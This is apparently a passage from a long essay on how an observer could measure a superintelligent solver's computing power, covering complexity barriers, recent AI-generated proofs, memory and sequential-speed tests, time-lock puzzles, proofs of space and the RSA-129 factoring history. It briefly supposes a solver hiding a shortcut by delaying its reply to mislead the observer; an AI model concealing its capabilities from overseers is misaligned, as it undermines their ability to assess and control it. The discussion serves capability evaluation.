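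Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. Aaronson notes that the existence of the closely related pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a long random-looking one, would imply that P ≠ NP. So natural proofs fail in the world most theorists think we live in, where some problems with checkable answers are very hard.

In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson added another barrier, called algebrization. Interactive proofs get past relativization by replacing statements about 0s and 1s with formulas that also accept other numbers. Aaronson and Wigderson extended the oracles to accept other numbers too, and found that the known proofs of this kind work with the extended oracles. They then showed that no proof that works with the extended oracles can settle P versus NP.

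### New proofs about arithmetic

A proof that avoids all three barriers could still succeed. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a related result, VP ≠ VNP, an arithmetic version of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. It concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To compute the permanent, you take every way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiply the numbers in each choice, and add up the products. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proofs show no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with a polynomial number of gates. He thinks they avoid the natural proofs barrier by using diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

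Anthropic's bound is too weak to help the observer much. For an *n* × *n* table it grows like exp((log *n*)^(4/3)), while the best known method takes about 2^*n* operations. The proof doesn't specify the constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the bound at *n* = 100 is about 2,100 operations, fewer than the 10,000 numbers in the table, and it overtakes the size of the table only at about *n* = 3,000. The best known method needs about 10^30 operations at *n* = 100, so the theorem doesn't rule out an unknown method that needs 10^26 times fewer.

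A day later, according to *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), OpenAI claimed to have proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, a more everyday problem, is exactly 9/4. If so, the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables grows like *n*^2.25, give or take an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. OpenAI had already published a method that fast in October, so the surprise was the claimed lower bound, which says that no method can have a smaller exponent. Aaronson had never expected that to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

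If the proof holds, this is about the best example so far of a natural problem for which theorists know both a good method and a matching minimum. An observer can also check a product quickly by multiplying both sides by a random column of numbers. At *n* = 1,000, though, *n*^2.25 is only about 5.6 million, compared with a million numbers in each table and a billion multiplications by the school method. A result about the exponent doesn't establish the minimum number of operations at any one size. The result also covers only methods built from arithmetic operations, and a solver can manipulate the individual bits instead.

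Opinions differ on whether a proof of P ≠ NP will follow soon. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader replied on the blog Computational Complexity that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months. The reader added that proving the best way to pack spheres must once have looked just as impossible, since it meant ruling out every other arrangement. Aaronson is open to the possibility that a proof will come within weeks.

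Knowing whether P equals NP would not be enough for the observer to work out how many steps the superintelligence's method takes. Fortnow points out that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, in which case the best practical methods could stay the same. If P and NP differ, fast methods might still handle all the cases people care about.

### Assuming a problem is hard

Since proofs are scarce, theorists often work from an assumption. The best known is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that any method for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case. Hundreds of papers use it to show that other problems are hard. An observer who trusted it could at least expect a series of growing 3-SAT probes to become exponentially harder, whatever method the solver used.

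OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine the proof but stressed that their involvement did not certify it. Anthropic published its own refutation a few hours later. Both companies had checked their proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Gasarch had warned a week earlier that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem. Still, by late November Aaronson was treating the hypothesis as refuted.

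Theorists had relied on this minimum for a generation, so its refutation shows that a respected assumption about *all* methods can fail. That seems to help the sceptics, but it doesn't give the solver a large gain on an actual 3-SAT probe, because the new method is only barely faster than exponential. For formulas whose number of conditions is proportional to the number of variables *N*, Wu and Wang give its running time as 2^(*C* × *N*/√log *N*), where *C* is a constant. With logarithms to base 2, √log *N* is about 3.2 for a thousand variables and 4.5 for a million, so the method could easily be slower than older ones at any size an observer would use. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* notes that Anthropic's own paper disclaims any consequence for solving formulas in practice.

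### Problems that are certainly hard

An obvious objection is that we could test the superintelligence on a problem that provably takes a lot of time, whatever the method. Such problems are known to exist without unproven assumptions. The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that for any reasonable time limit *f*(*n*), some problem can be solved in about *f*(*n*) steps but not in a time that grows more slowly than *f*(*n*)/log *f*(*n*). For example, some problem can be solved in about 2^*n* steps, but no method solves it in 1.9^*n*.

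The proof gives an example of such a problem. The input is the text of a program, *n* bits long. The task is to run the program on its own text for up to 2^*n* steps, then answer "no" if the program outputs "yes", and "yes" if it outputs "no" or doesn't finish. Following these instructions solves the problem in roughly 2^*n* steps.

Suppose a program called Fast solves this problem in 1.9^*n* steps, and we run it on its own text. If the text is short, we pad it with comments until 2^*n* steps are more than enough to simulate Fast's 1.9^*n*. The simulation then finishes in time, so by definition the correct answer is the opposite of Fast's output. Fast therefore gets this input wrong, so no such program exists.

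This is a real lower bound, but the observer can't do much with it. The only input on which the proof shows Fast failing is Fast's own text, suitably padded. To expose a solver that takes a shortcut, the observer would have to send it the text of its own program, which is hidden. Other inputs may be trivial. If the observer sends a short program that prints "yes" and stops, anyone can see that the answer is "no" without simulating 2^*n* steps.

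The theorem concerns the *worst case*. It guarantees that every fast program fails on some question, but a particular question may be much easier. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a classic hard problem, and trying every route is hopeless for even a hundred cities. Yet Eurasia Review reports that researchers found the shortest route through 24,978 places in Sweden, and proved that it was the shortest, with the equivalent of about 85 years of work on one processor. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions an exact solution for 85,900 cities and a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length.

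Michael Rabin proved a stronger result than worst-case hardness in 1960. He showed that for any time limit there are yes-or-no problems on which every correct program exceeds the limit for all but finitely many inputs. But those exceptions can include every question anyone will ever ask. A program can store the answers to the first billion inputs in a table, at one bit each, and compute only the rest, and Rabin's theorem still holds for it.

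A large batch of unpredictable questions would keep the superintelligence from relying on stored answers. But the observer would still need to know that the questions were hard on average, which neither theorem shows, and be able to check the answers. As Aaronson points out, none of the problems that provably take exponential time are in NP, so there is no reason to expect short proofs that the answers are right. Interactive proofs can help with some of these problems, but only to check the answer.

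### Is there a best method?

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no most efficient method, whereas we have so far assumed that every problem has one, even if nobody can find it. His *speedup theorem* shows how to take any chosen degree of improvement, such as replacing a running time by its logarithm, and construct a problem for which every program can be improved by at least that much. In the logarithm example, if one program takes *T*(*n*) steps, another takes at most log *T*(*n*), except on finitely many inputs. The second program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end.

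A problem therefore need not have a true operation count. If it has none, no upper limit on the solver's unknown gain could hold at every problem size, whatever theorists prove in future.

In practice the theorem hardly affects the observer. Blum constructed his problems to have speedups, and when the speedups are this large, every program that solves the problem is hopelessly slow, since otherwise taking a few logarithms would bring the running time below one step. The theorem also concerns how running time grows with input size. Any single question has a smallest possible number of steps, because the number is whole and can't fall forever. A program whose running time grows more slowly may be faster only on inputs larger than any the observer would send.

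For problems with checkable answers, Leonid Levin found in 1973 that there is a best method, up to a constant factor. His *universal search* runs every possible program at once, giving a program that is ℓ bits long about 1/2^ℓ of the time. It checks each output and stops at the first correct answer. If some program of length ℓ finds and checks the answer in *T* steps, universal search finds one in about 2^ℓ × *T* steps. The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, so universal search's running time grows no faster than that of the best possible program.

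So the observer already has a method that is nearly optimal in the theorist's sense. If P = NP, universal search already solves every NP search problem in polynomial time whenever a solution exists. But nobody knows how its running time grows, so it can't be used to find the missing value of *c*(*n*). The constant factor is also usually enormous. If the best program is only 1,000 bits long, the length of about 125 characters of text, the factor is roughly 10^301.

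Universal search is feasible, however, for very short programs. If an unknown 40-bit program solves a probe in a million steps, universal search would find the answer in about 10^18 steps, or one second on a machine that performs 10^18 operations a second. A solver with enough hardware can therefore discover short methods that people have missed, which is a simple case of the search that Smith's theorem describes.

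The observer can also run universal search on the probe before sending it. If the search finds no answer in 10^18 steps, or about 2^60, then for any program that answers the probe, the length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the running time must be at least about 60. That rules out every 30-bit program that takes less than about a billion steps. This gives the observer the lower bound they wanted for a particular question, but it covers only tiny programs, and a superintelligence's software could be billions of bits long.

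### How likely is a large gain?

People who think hard problems do measure computing power can accept all of these theorems. They reply that a missing proof of hardness is not evidence of an efficient method. Nearly every function is hard, yet nobody can prove that any particular one is, so theorists would lack lower bounds for factoring and 3-SAT even if both were as hard as they look. The natural proofs barrier even suggests why hardness would be difficult to prove when it is real.

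On this view, the observer should assign probabilities to the unknown gain instead of waiting for a ceiling on it. In the earlier example, *r* × *g* was at least 10^18. An observer who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the gain exceeds a million can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the solver performs at least 10^12 operations a second.

The weak point is the 5 per cent. Aaronson put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 97 per cent before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, 95 per cent afterwards and 96 per cent once VP ≠ VNP had been proved. But an observer can't use those figures, because P ≠ NP is compatible with an enormous gain on a probe of any given size. The probability has to come from other evidence, such as how often people have found much better methods for well-studied problems and how much better those methods were.

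Recent evidence is mixed on how much known methods can be improved. Aaronson describes a new method, whose main ideas came from an AI system, for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. It settled a question that had been open for decades, but the old method's operation count was already so close to the minimum that almost no improvement was possible. But he is also "virtually certain" that AI laboratories hold unpublished results that would break some of the cryptography now in use, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). He doesn't know what they are, and nobody has confirmed them. If he is right, the best publicly known method is already not the best that anyone has, and a superintelligence could be much further ahead. The two sides mainly disagree about how far ahead it could plausibly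 be.

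## The case for probes that a better method cannot shortcut

Supporters of the third view concede that nobody can prove a useful minimum for the number of operations behind most hard answers. They propose testing memory and sequential speed instead, which are also part of computing capacity. An observer can build probes for these on which a better method has little advantage, or provably none.

These probes differ in how much the observer must assume. A memory test relies on no unproven mathematics. The best known test of sequential speed fails if the solver can factor large numbers, and tests that combine memory with speed depend on an idealised model of hash functions. None sets a useful unconditional minimum for total operations per second, which is probably what most people mean by computing power.

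### Storing random data

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a solver has a petabyte (10^15 bytes) of memory. The observer generates a petabyte of random data from a physical source, such as electrical noise, and sends it to the solver in a trillion blocks of 1,000 bytes. The observer keeps copies of only 300 randomly chosen blocks, along with their positions. After sending the last block, the observer asks the solver to return those 300 blocks.

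A solver that stored everything gets them all right. One that stored only 90 per cent can't know which blocks the observer copied, so each question has a 90 per cent chance of landing on a block it still has. Guessing a missing block is hopeless, because a block has 2^8,000 possible values. The chance of passing all 300 checks is therefore

0.9^300 ≈ 2 × 10^−14.

The 300 copies take up about 300 kilobytes, so the observer can test a memory about three billion times larger than the one used to check it. A solver that kept only 99 per cent of the blocks would still pass about one time in twenty, so passing doesn't prove that it kept them all. The observer would need roughly 3,150 copied blocks to reduce that chance to 2 × 10^−14.

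Tests of this kind come from cloud storage, where a customer wants to check that a company still has a large file without downloading it. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) calls its version a *proof of retrievability*. The customer encrypts the file, hides random check blocks at secret positions in it, and later asks for some of them. If the company has lost 20 per cent of the file, each check block has about a one in five chance of exposing the loss, so a few hundred almost certainly will. The customer also adds redundancy to the file beforehand, which can repair losses too small for the checks to detect. An observer testing memory needs neither the encryption nor special check blocks, because all the data are random and any block can serve as a check.

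Paterson, Stinson and Upadhyay (2012), in *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability*, analysed such checks assuming that the company has unlimited computing power, which is the right assumption for a superintelligence. In their simplest scheme, the customer copies one block at a random position and asks for it later. They imagine asking the company's answering program every possible question and reconstructing the file from the replies. Suppose the customer has added enough redundancy that any two possible files differ in at least a fifth of their blocks. If the program would answer more than 90 per cent of the questions correctly, the replies are closer to the true file than to any other, so they determine the whole file. The company must then still have all the information in the file, though it may store it in any form.

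### Why a better method can't shrink the data

A memory of *m* bits has 2^*m* possible states, while a string of *n* random bits has 2^*n* possible values. The string the solver reproduces later depends on the state of its memory, so it can reproduce at most 2^*m* of those strings. Its chance of reproducing the one it received is therefore at most 2^*m*/2^*n*. A solver whose memory is even 100 bits smaller than the string succeeds less than once in 10^30 attempts. This limit holds regardless of the solver's speed or software. Compression works on ordinary text only because most strings of letters never occur in it.

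The observer asks for a few blocks, though, and not for the whole string, so a solver might accept some errors in return for using less memory. With single bits in place of long blocks, this would work to some extent. To recover each bit with probability *p*, a solver needs at least (1 − *H*(*p*)) × *n* bits of memory, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.9 that comes to about 53 per cent of *n*. A solver that stored some bits exactly and guessed the rest would need 80 per cent to do as well, so a clever encoding does save memory. It still fails the test, because the probability that 300 answers are all correct when each is 90 per cent reliable is only 2 × 10^−14. With blocks of 8,000 bits, the saving also almost disappears, because the encoding can save at most the information about which blocks it gets wrong, which is no more than one bit per block.

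A *qubit*, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. In 1973 Alexander Holevo proved that no measurement of *m* qubits yields more than *m* bits of information about what someone stored in them. Replacing bits with qubits therefore does not increase how much stored information can be read out, even though a full description of *m* qubits takes about 2^*m* numbers.

Holevo's theorem is enough only when the observer asks for everything back. When the observer asks for one item, the solver can wait for the question and then choose a measurement that suits it, even if that measurement destroys everything else. Nayak's *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* ruled out a possibility physicists had wondered about, that a few qubits could hold a whole telephone directory from which the owner could look up any one number, but only one. His minimum,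 the (1 − *H*(*p*)) × *n* given above, applies to qubits as well as to bits. Ordinary encodings come very close to it, so qubits offer almost no advantage for long strings. Nayak also showed that the limit of 2^*m*/2^*n* holds for qubits.

Quantum memory does offer small gains. *Simple and general bounds on quantum random access codes* (Farkas, Miklin and Tavakoli, 2023) gives the exact probabilities. One qubit can store two bits so that either can be recovered with probability ½(1 + 1/√2), or about 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for one ordinary bit. If the solver must store two blocks, each with *d* possible values, in a quantum memory the size of one block, the best probability of recovering either is ½(1 + 1/√*d*). For blocks of 20 bits, *d* is about a million and the probability is 50.05 per cent, hardly better than keeping one block and guessing the other. Long blocks therefore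 make the quantum advantage negligible as well.

The observer does have to ask for the stored data itself. *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources* (2025) describes a different kind of task, which a Quantinuum machine performed with 12 qubits. Any classical method would need at least 62 bits of memory to do comparably well. With 26 qubits, a classical method would need at least 1.1 million bits to get a near-perfect score. The machine produced samples that fitted a description and did not return stored data, so the experiment does not contradict Nayak's result. But an observer who used such a task to measure memory could overestimate it enormously.

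### Where the memory test stops

The test is weaker if the observer produces the petabyte from a short key, say 256 bits, using a program that stretches the key into random-looking data. A solver that worked out the key could throw the petabyte away, store only the key and pass every check. A short key would let the observer regenerate any block on demand and ask as many questions as they liked, without storing the petabyte. But the test would then depend on pseudorandom generators, which nobody has proved to exist, and it was supposed to avoid that uncertainty.

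Juels and Kaliski's main scheme uses a short key. They point out that truly random check blocks would free the scheme from any assumption about hard-to-reverse functions, but the customer's secret would then have to grow with the number of checks. They also cite a proof by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum that a scheme with a much smaller secret can exist only if hard-to-reverse functions exist. An observer who wants no assumptions therefore has to accept a limited number of questions, because a copied block is no longer secret once the observer has asked for it.

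A more serious limitation is that the test cannot show that a solver can store more data than it was sent. Sending a petabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over nine days, and the result would not distinguish a solver with one petabyte of storage from a solver with a thousand. Rodriguez's DMT experiment would be a poor setting for the test because 200 random digits amount to only about 664 bits.

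The memory may also belong to someone else. A pass shows that the data can be retrieved through the solver, which could have rented the storage or given the blocks to someone else to keep. If a reply arrives within a millisecond, the data must be within 150 kilometres, because nothing travels faster than light, but they could still be on someone else's computer. A server can also pass some kinds of check and then refuse to return the file, as *proof of replication* describes. That matters to storage customers, but not to an observer who only wants to know that the memory exists.

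### A chain of squarings

To measure sequential speed, the observer needs a computation in which each step can start only after the previous one finishes. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, designed one to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen time had passed. The message could be a sealed auction bid or a diary meant to stay closed for fifty years.

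Encrypting a message with a short key is a poor way to control how long it stays secret, even if trying every key would take about the right time. A thousand computers can divide up the keys and finish a thousand times sooner, and a lucky search may end almost at once. Rivest and his co-authors wanted a puzzle whose work could not be divided, like pregnancy, since "two women can't have a baby in 4.5 months".

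Their *time-lock puzzle* starts with two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, whose product *n* is public. The solver takes a number such as 2, squares it, divides by *n* and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on each new remainder until it has done *t* squarings. Jane Street's *really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* reproduces a toy example with *n* = 11 × 23 = 253 and *t* = 10. The successive results are 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71, so the answer is 71. Nobody knows how to get the tenth result much sooner by dividing the work among ten machines.

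The observer, who chose the primes, can check the answer far more quickly. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2^10, or 1,024. When only remainders on division by *n* matter, the observer can use Euler's theorem to replace this exponent with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). That product is 10 × 22 = 220, and dividing 1,024 by 220 leaves 144. The answer is therefore the remainder of 2^144, which equals 2^128 × 2^16. The remainders for these two powers are the seventh and fourth results in the list, 36 and 9. Multiplying them gives 324, which leaves 71 on division by 253.

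The shortcut saves little with ten squarings, but with 80 trillion squarings and a 617-digit *n*, it takes only about 3,000 multiplications. A weak observer can therefore set a chain that would take a fast machine years and check the result in well under a second. If the solver had no shortcut and returns the right answer to a chain of *t* squarings after *T* seconds, it averaged at least *t*/*T* squarings a second, one after another.

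### The puzzle that was meant to last 35 years

In April 1999 the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) marked its 35th birthday with a time capsule, and Ronald Rivest designed a puzzle, LCS35, to keep it shut for 35 years. Rivest explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* how he chose the number of squarings needed to solve it. He estimated that a computer of the day could do 3,000 a second, or 94.6 billion a year, and assumed that speeds would rise 13-fold by 2012 and another fivefold after that. He settled on 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, which would have taken about 842 years at the 1999 speed.

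The puzzle lasted twenty years. According to *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019), the Belgian programmer Bernard Fabrot finished it on 15 April 2019, after three years and three months of computing on an ordinary PC processor. A group called Cryptophage finished on 10 May after only two months, using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange for a particular job.

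LCS35 offers a rare check on whether an observer can infer computing speed from an answer and the time taken to produce it. Dividing the number of squarings by the time taken gives about 777,000 a second for Fabrot, who took three and a quarter years, and about 15 million a second for Cryptophage, which took two months. Both estimates are within 6 per cent of the solvers' own figures, which come from a mailing-list discussion. Åberg (2019), in *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35*, quotes Fabrot as saying that a billion squarings took him about 22 minutes, or 758,000 a second. Desnogues (2019) reports that Cryptophage's FPGA took 70 nanoseconds per squaring, or 14.3 million a second.

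But these rates count squarings, and how much hardware a squaring takes depends on the method. By Fabrot's count, his processor needed about 5,150 clock ticks per squaring. An observer who assumed the same of Cryptophage's chip would infer a clock running at 74 gigahertz, about 19 times as fast as Fabrot's. But the chip was an FPGA, and FPGAs have slow clocks. Jane Street describes a later design, for numbers half as long, that ran at 0.16 gigahertz and finished a squaring in four ticks. It needed so few because a squaring consists of many small multiplications that can run side by side. A better method can therefore still speed up each squaring by an unknown amount, even though nobody has found a way to skip squarings.

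This is also why the puzzle was solved early. Fabrot (2019) thinks that the 1999 estimate of 3,000 squarings a second was about right and that Rivest underestimated the later improvement by a factor of about ten. Processors moved from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic, instructions took fewer ticks, and software improved. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest similarly says that solvers still had to do the 80 trillion squarings, but each had become much faster than he predicted. When he set a successor puzzle in 2019, he gave a target of 50 years in his talk, while MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives only "(at least) 15".

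A tenfold error is bad for a time capsule but fairly small for an observer who can't tell a laptop from a supercomputer. A single squaring also leaves much less room for improvement than a whole algorithm does. Hans Åberg imagined hardware that did one squaring per tick of a 4-gigahertz clock. It would finish LCS35 in about five and a half hours, 280 times as fast as the FPGA, but Laurent Desnogues doubted that anyone could build it.

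### If the solver can factor the modulus

The much larger danger is that the solver finds the two primes and can then use the observer's shortcut. Rivest and colleagues note that working out (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) from *n* is provably as hard as factoring *n*. A shortcut that doesn't need this number might still exist, and they say only that repeated squaring "seems" to be intrinsically sequential. Cryptographers have since proved that any speed-up of the squaring would be as hard as factoring for solvers restricted to certain algebraic steps. The test is then about as safe as factoring is hard, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The 617-digit modulus of LCS35 is far longer than any number of its kind publicly factored, but a superintelligence might have a better factoring method or a large quantum computer.

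Suppose a solver as fast as Fabrot's PC already knew the factors. It would need about 4 milliseconds for the 3,000 multiplications, and the observer would calculate a speed of 2 × 10^16 squarings a second. At that speed, light would travel about 15 nanometres during each squaring, much less than the width of any circuit that could hold a 617-digit number, so the observer should conclude that the solver took a shortcut. Total operations per second have no such obvious limit, because a solver can always use more machines. However, a solver could hide its shortcut by waiting a few months before replying.

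An observer who distrusts factoring can ask for the result of applying a hash function to its own output a trillion times. This problem has no secret primes that the solver could find or that the observer could use to check the answer quickly. Checking the whole chain therefore takes as many hashes as computing it, although the observer could ask for intermediate values and check the pieces on many machines at once.

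### Functions that need memory

The hash function that Bitcoin uses needs very little memory, so a mining chip can hold many copies of the circuit. Custom chips also threaten passwords, because websites usually store a hash of each password, and a thief who steals the hashes can use such chips to try billions of guesses. In *Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions*, Percival proposed *memory-hard* functions, which are hard to compute without a lot of memory. Alwen, Chen and colleagues explain in *Scrypt is Maximally Memory-Hard* that this helps because memory costs about the same on any machine, while custom chips make computation much cheaper.

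Percival's function, scrypt, works in two stages. In the first, the solver hashes the input, hashes the result, and so on until it has a list of *n* values, say a million values of 1,000 bytes each, or a gigabyte. In the second, it uses the last value to pick a position in the list, combines the value stored there with the current one, and hashes the combination. The result determines the next position, and the solver repeats this *n* times, so it can't tell which stored value it will need next until it has finished the current step.

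A solver with less memory could keep only every tenth value. When it needs one of the others, it goes back to the nearest earlier value it kept and hashes forward, which takes 4.5 extra hashes on average. The total rises from 2*n* hashes to 6.5*n*, so the solver does 3.25 times as much hashing with a tenth of the memory. If it keeps only every hundredth value, it does nearly 26 times as much. Beyond that, each halving of the memory roughly doubles the work. A correct and timely answer is therefore evidence about memory and speed together, since a solver that hashes very fast can make up for having little memory.

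Alwen and colleagues proved that no method can escape this trade-off by much, even if it computes many hashes at once. They showed that the memory in use, summed over every step of the computation, must grow in proportion to *n*² times the length of a value, which is as much as any function using *n* hashes could require.

The proof treats the hash function as a *random oracle*, an imaginary device that returns a fresh random string for each new input and the same string whenever the input is repeated. A solver can only submit inputs and read outputs, so it can't look inside the device, start a hash and finish it later, or reuse part of one hash in another. It can do all of these things with a real hash function, which is a short public program. For example, AsicBoost saved Bitcoin miners up to a quarter of their work by sharing one stage between several hashes. The proof therefore rules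 out every shortcut that comes from how the hashes are arranged, but not a more efficient way of computing each one. This is still much better than having no proof, and the remaining gap is easier to study than the space of all possible methods.

A proof of memory-hardness in an idealised model is useful only if the model fits the solver. Argon2i, a newer password function than scrypt, reads its memory in an order that doesn't depend on the password, so someone watching the memory accesses can't learn the password from them. But because the order is predictable, a solver can plan which values to keep and which to recompute. Researchers had proved Argon2i memory-hard against a machine with a single processor. Joël Alwen and Jeremiah Blocki then showed that, when solvers can compute many hashes in parallel, no function with a predictable order can be as memory-hard as scrypt, and they gave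 a parallel algorithm that computes Argon2i with fewer resources. An observer who relied on the single-processor proof and used Argon2i to measure memory would have overestimated the memory of a solver with many processors. Since a superintelligence may well have many processors, only proofs for the parallel model are of much use here.

### Proofs of space

The same ideas let an observer test a large memory without sending much data. In a *proof of space*, the observer sends a short random seed and a diagram of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. The solver labels each point with the hash of the labels on the points whose arrows lead to it. After computing all the labels, it sends the observer a short hash that commits it to them. The observer asks for a few randomly chosen labels and the labels they depend on, and checks that the hashes match.

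A solver that has stored the labels can answer at once, but one that discarded them has to recompute them, which takes a long chain of hashes if the diagram is well chosen. Alwen, Chen and colleagues point out in *On the Complexity of Scrypt and Proofs of Space* (2016) that scrypt's memory-hardness reduces to the same labelling problem with a simpler diagram.

The petabyte made from a short key failed as a memory test because a solver that knew the key could regenerate any block as quickly as the observer could. Here the solver has the seed from the start, but the test still works because regenerating the labels is slow. The observer can therefore test far more memory than the connection could fill in a reasonable time, though it has to rely on the random oracle and set a strict time limit. A solver that computes long chains of hashes fast enough could rebuild missing labels before the limit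 and appear to have memory it lacks.

### Questions about a hidden list

Some problems have a proved minimum number of questions because the observer controls the solver's access to the input. Suppose the observer puts a mark in one of a million boxes at random. The solver names a box, and the observer says whether the mark is there. Until it is found, the mark is equally likely to be in any box the solver hasn't asked about. Any non-quantum solver therefore needs about half a million questions on average, whatever its method, and one that stops after a thousand has about a 0.1 per cent chance of success. A quantum solver could do better if the observer let it ask about many boxes at once.

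These minimums, called *query bounds*, are as secure as the counting argument for random data, but the observer learns very little about the solver from them. To search the million boxes, the solver needs only a 20-bit counter and one addition per question. It can't ask questions faster than the observer answers them, so a weak observer will never see a strong solver at full speed. The count also leaves out any computing the solver does between questions. For example, a solver could ask a single question to get the observer's 617-digit number, then do any amount of work to factor it.

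One theorem connects what the observer sends to what the solver must have inside. In *parity learning*, the observer picks a secret string of *n* bits, which the solver has to work out. The observer sends random strings of the same length, each with an extra bit that shows whether the random string and the secret both have a 1 in an odd or even number of positions. If the secret is 1011 and the random string is 1101, they share a 1 in the first and last positions, so the extra bit indicates even.

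Slightly more than *n* samples are enough to determine it. As *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) explains, a solver can store *n* + 1 of them in about (*n* + 1)² bits and solve the resulting equations by eliminating one unknown at a time. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proved that a solver with less than *n*²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many samples, whatever method it uses and however fast it is. Before this proof, nobody had established such a minimum for a learning problem, even for solvers with barely enough memory to hold one sample.

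For a secret of a million bits, the observer would send about 125 gigabytes of samples, and a correct answer would show that the solver had at least 5 gigabytes of memory. Sending the same amount of plain random data, with 300 copied blocks, would establish more than 112 gigabytes. Raz's theorem is therefore a much worse way to measure memory than asking for the data back. It is remarkable because it proves that a particular computation needs a particular amount of hardware. The observer would like to prove a similar result about operations, but can't yet.

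## How far better methods have upset past estimates

People sometimes publish an estimate of how much computing a problem will take long before anyone solves it. The gap between that estimate and the computing actually used shows how wrong an observer could have been about a solver with better methods. The most famous case is a factoring challenge from 1977.

### Forty quadrillion years

That August, Martin Gardner's column in Scientific American introduced the public to RSA encryption, which Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had invented at MIT. The column printed an encrypted message and a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. Anyone who found the number's two prime factors could decrypt the message, and the inventors offered $100 for the solution. According to Scientific American's *record 232 digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, Rivest estimated that finding it would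 take 40 quadrillion (4 × 10^16) years with the technology of the day.

The estimate assumed a machine far faster than any available. In *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, Atkins, Graff and colleagues went back to the letter in which Rivest gave Gardner the figure of forty quadrillion years. The letter concerned a slightly smaller, 125-digit number, and assumed a machine that could multiply two numbers of that length and take the remainder on dividing by a third, all in one nanosecond. In forty quadrillion years, such a machine would do about 1.3 × 10^33 of these multiplications.

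Rivest could not remember how he arrived at this estimate. Atkins and colleagues suspect that he used Pollard's rho method, which needs about 4√*p* multiplications to find a prime factor *p*. For a 63-digit prime, that is at most 1.3 × 10^32 multiplications, so he may have miscounted the zeros, and the answer should have been 4 quadrillion years.

The team found the factors on 2 April 1994 using the quadratic sieve, which involves finding two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For example, when divided by 253, the toy number from the time-lock puzzle, 16² leaves 3 and 19² leaves 108. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 324, or 18². So (16 × 19)² and 18² leave the same remainder, and 253 must divide the difference between them, (304 − 18) × (304 + 18). The first bracket is 286, and the largest number that divides both 286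 and 253 is 11, one of the two prime factors of 253.

For a 129-digit number, the hard part is finding enough remainders whose prime factors are almost all small, because only those are easy to combine into squares. About 600 volunteers searched for them on more than 1,600 machines, including ordinary PCs, Cray supercomputers and two fax machines. They collected 8.4 million usable results in less than 220 days. A parallel computer then spent 45 hours working out which ones to multiply together. The first three combinations gave only the trivial factorisation, and the fourth gave the prime factors. The team used the decrypted message as the title of its paper.

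The whole job took 4,000 to 6,000 MIPS-years. One MIPS-year is the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions per second.

### Method or hardware?

Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered* credits the result to vastly better mathematics and considerably more powerful computers. But Rivest's estimate had already assumed a more powerful computer than anyone had in 1994. Atkins and colleagues rate his imaginary machine at about 3 million MIPS. If the volunteers did 5,000 MIPS-years of work in 220 days, their machines together averaged about 8,300 MIPS, about 360 times slower than Rivest's.

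The quadratic sieve would have taken about 15 hours on Rivest's machine, provided its memory could keep up. Compared with his estimate of 40 quadrillion years on the same hardware, that is a speedup of about 2 × 10^19, or 2 × 10^18 if he did add a zero by mistake. So better methods account for the entire error. The real hardware was slower than he had assumed, which offset a small part of the speedup.

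An observer in 1977 who believed the estimate and received the factors after 220 days would have inferred that the solver had about 7 × 10^16 machines like Rivest's. The solver actually had the equivalent of 1/360 of one.

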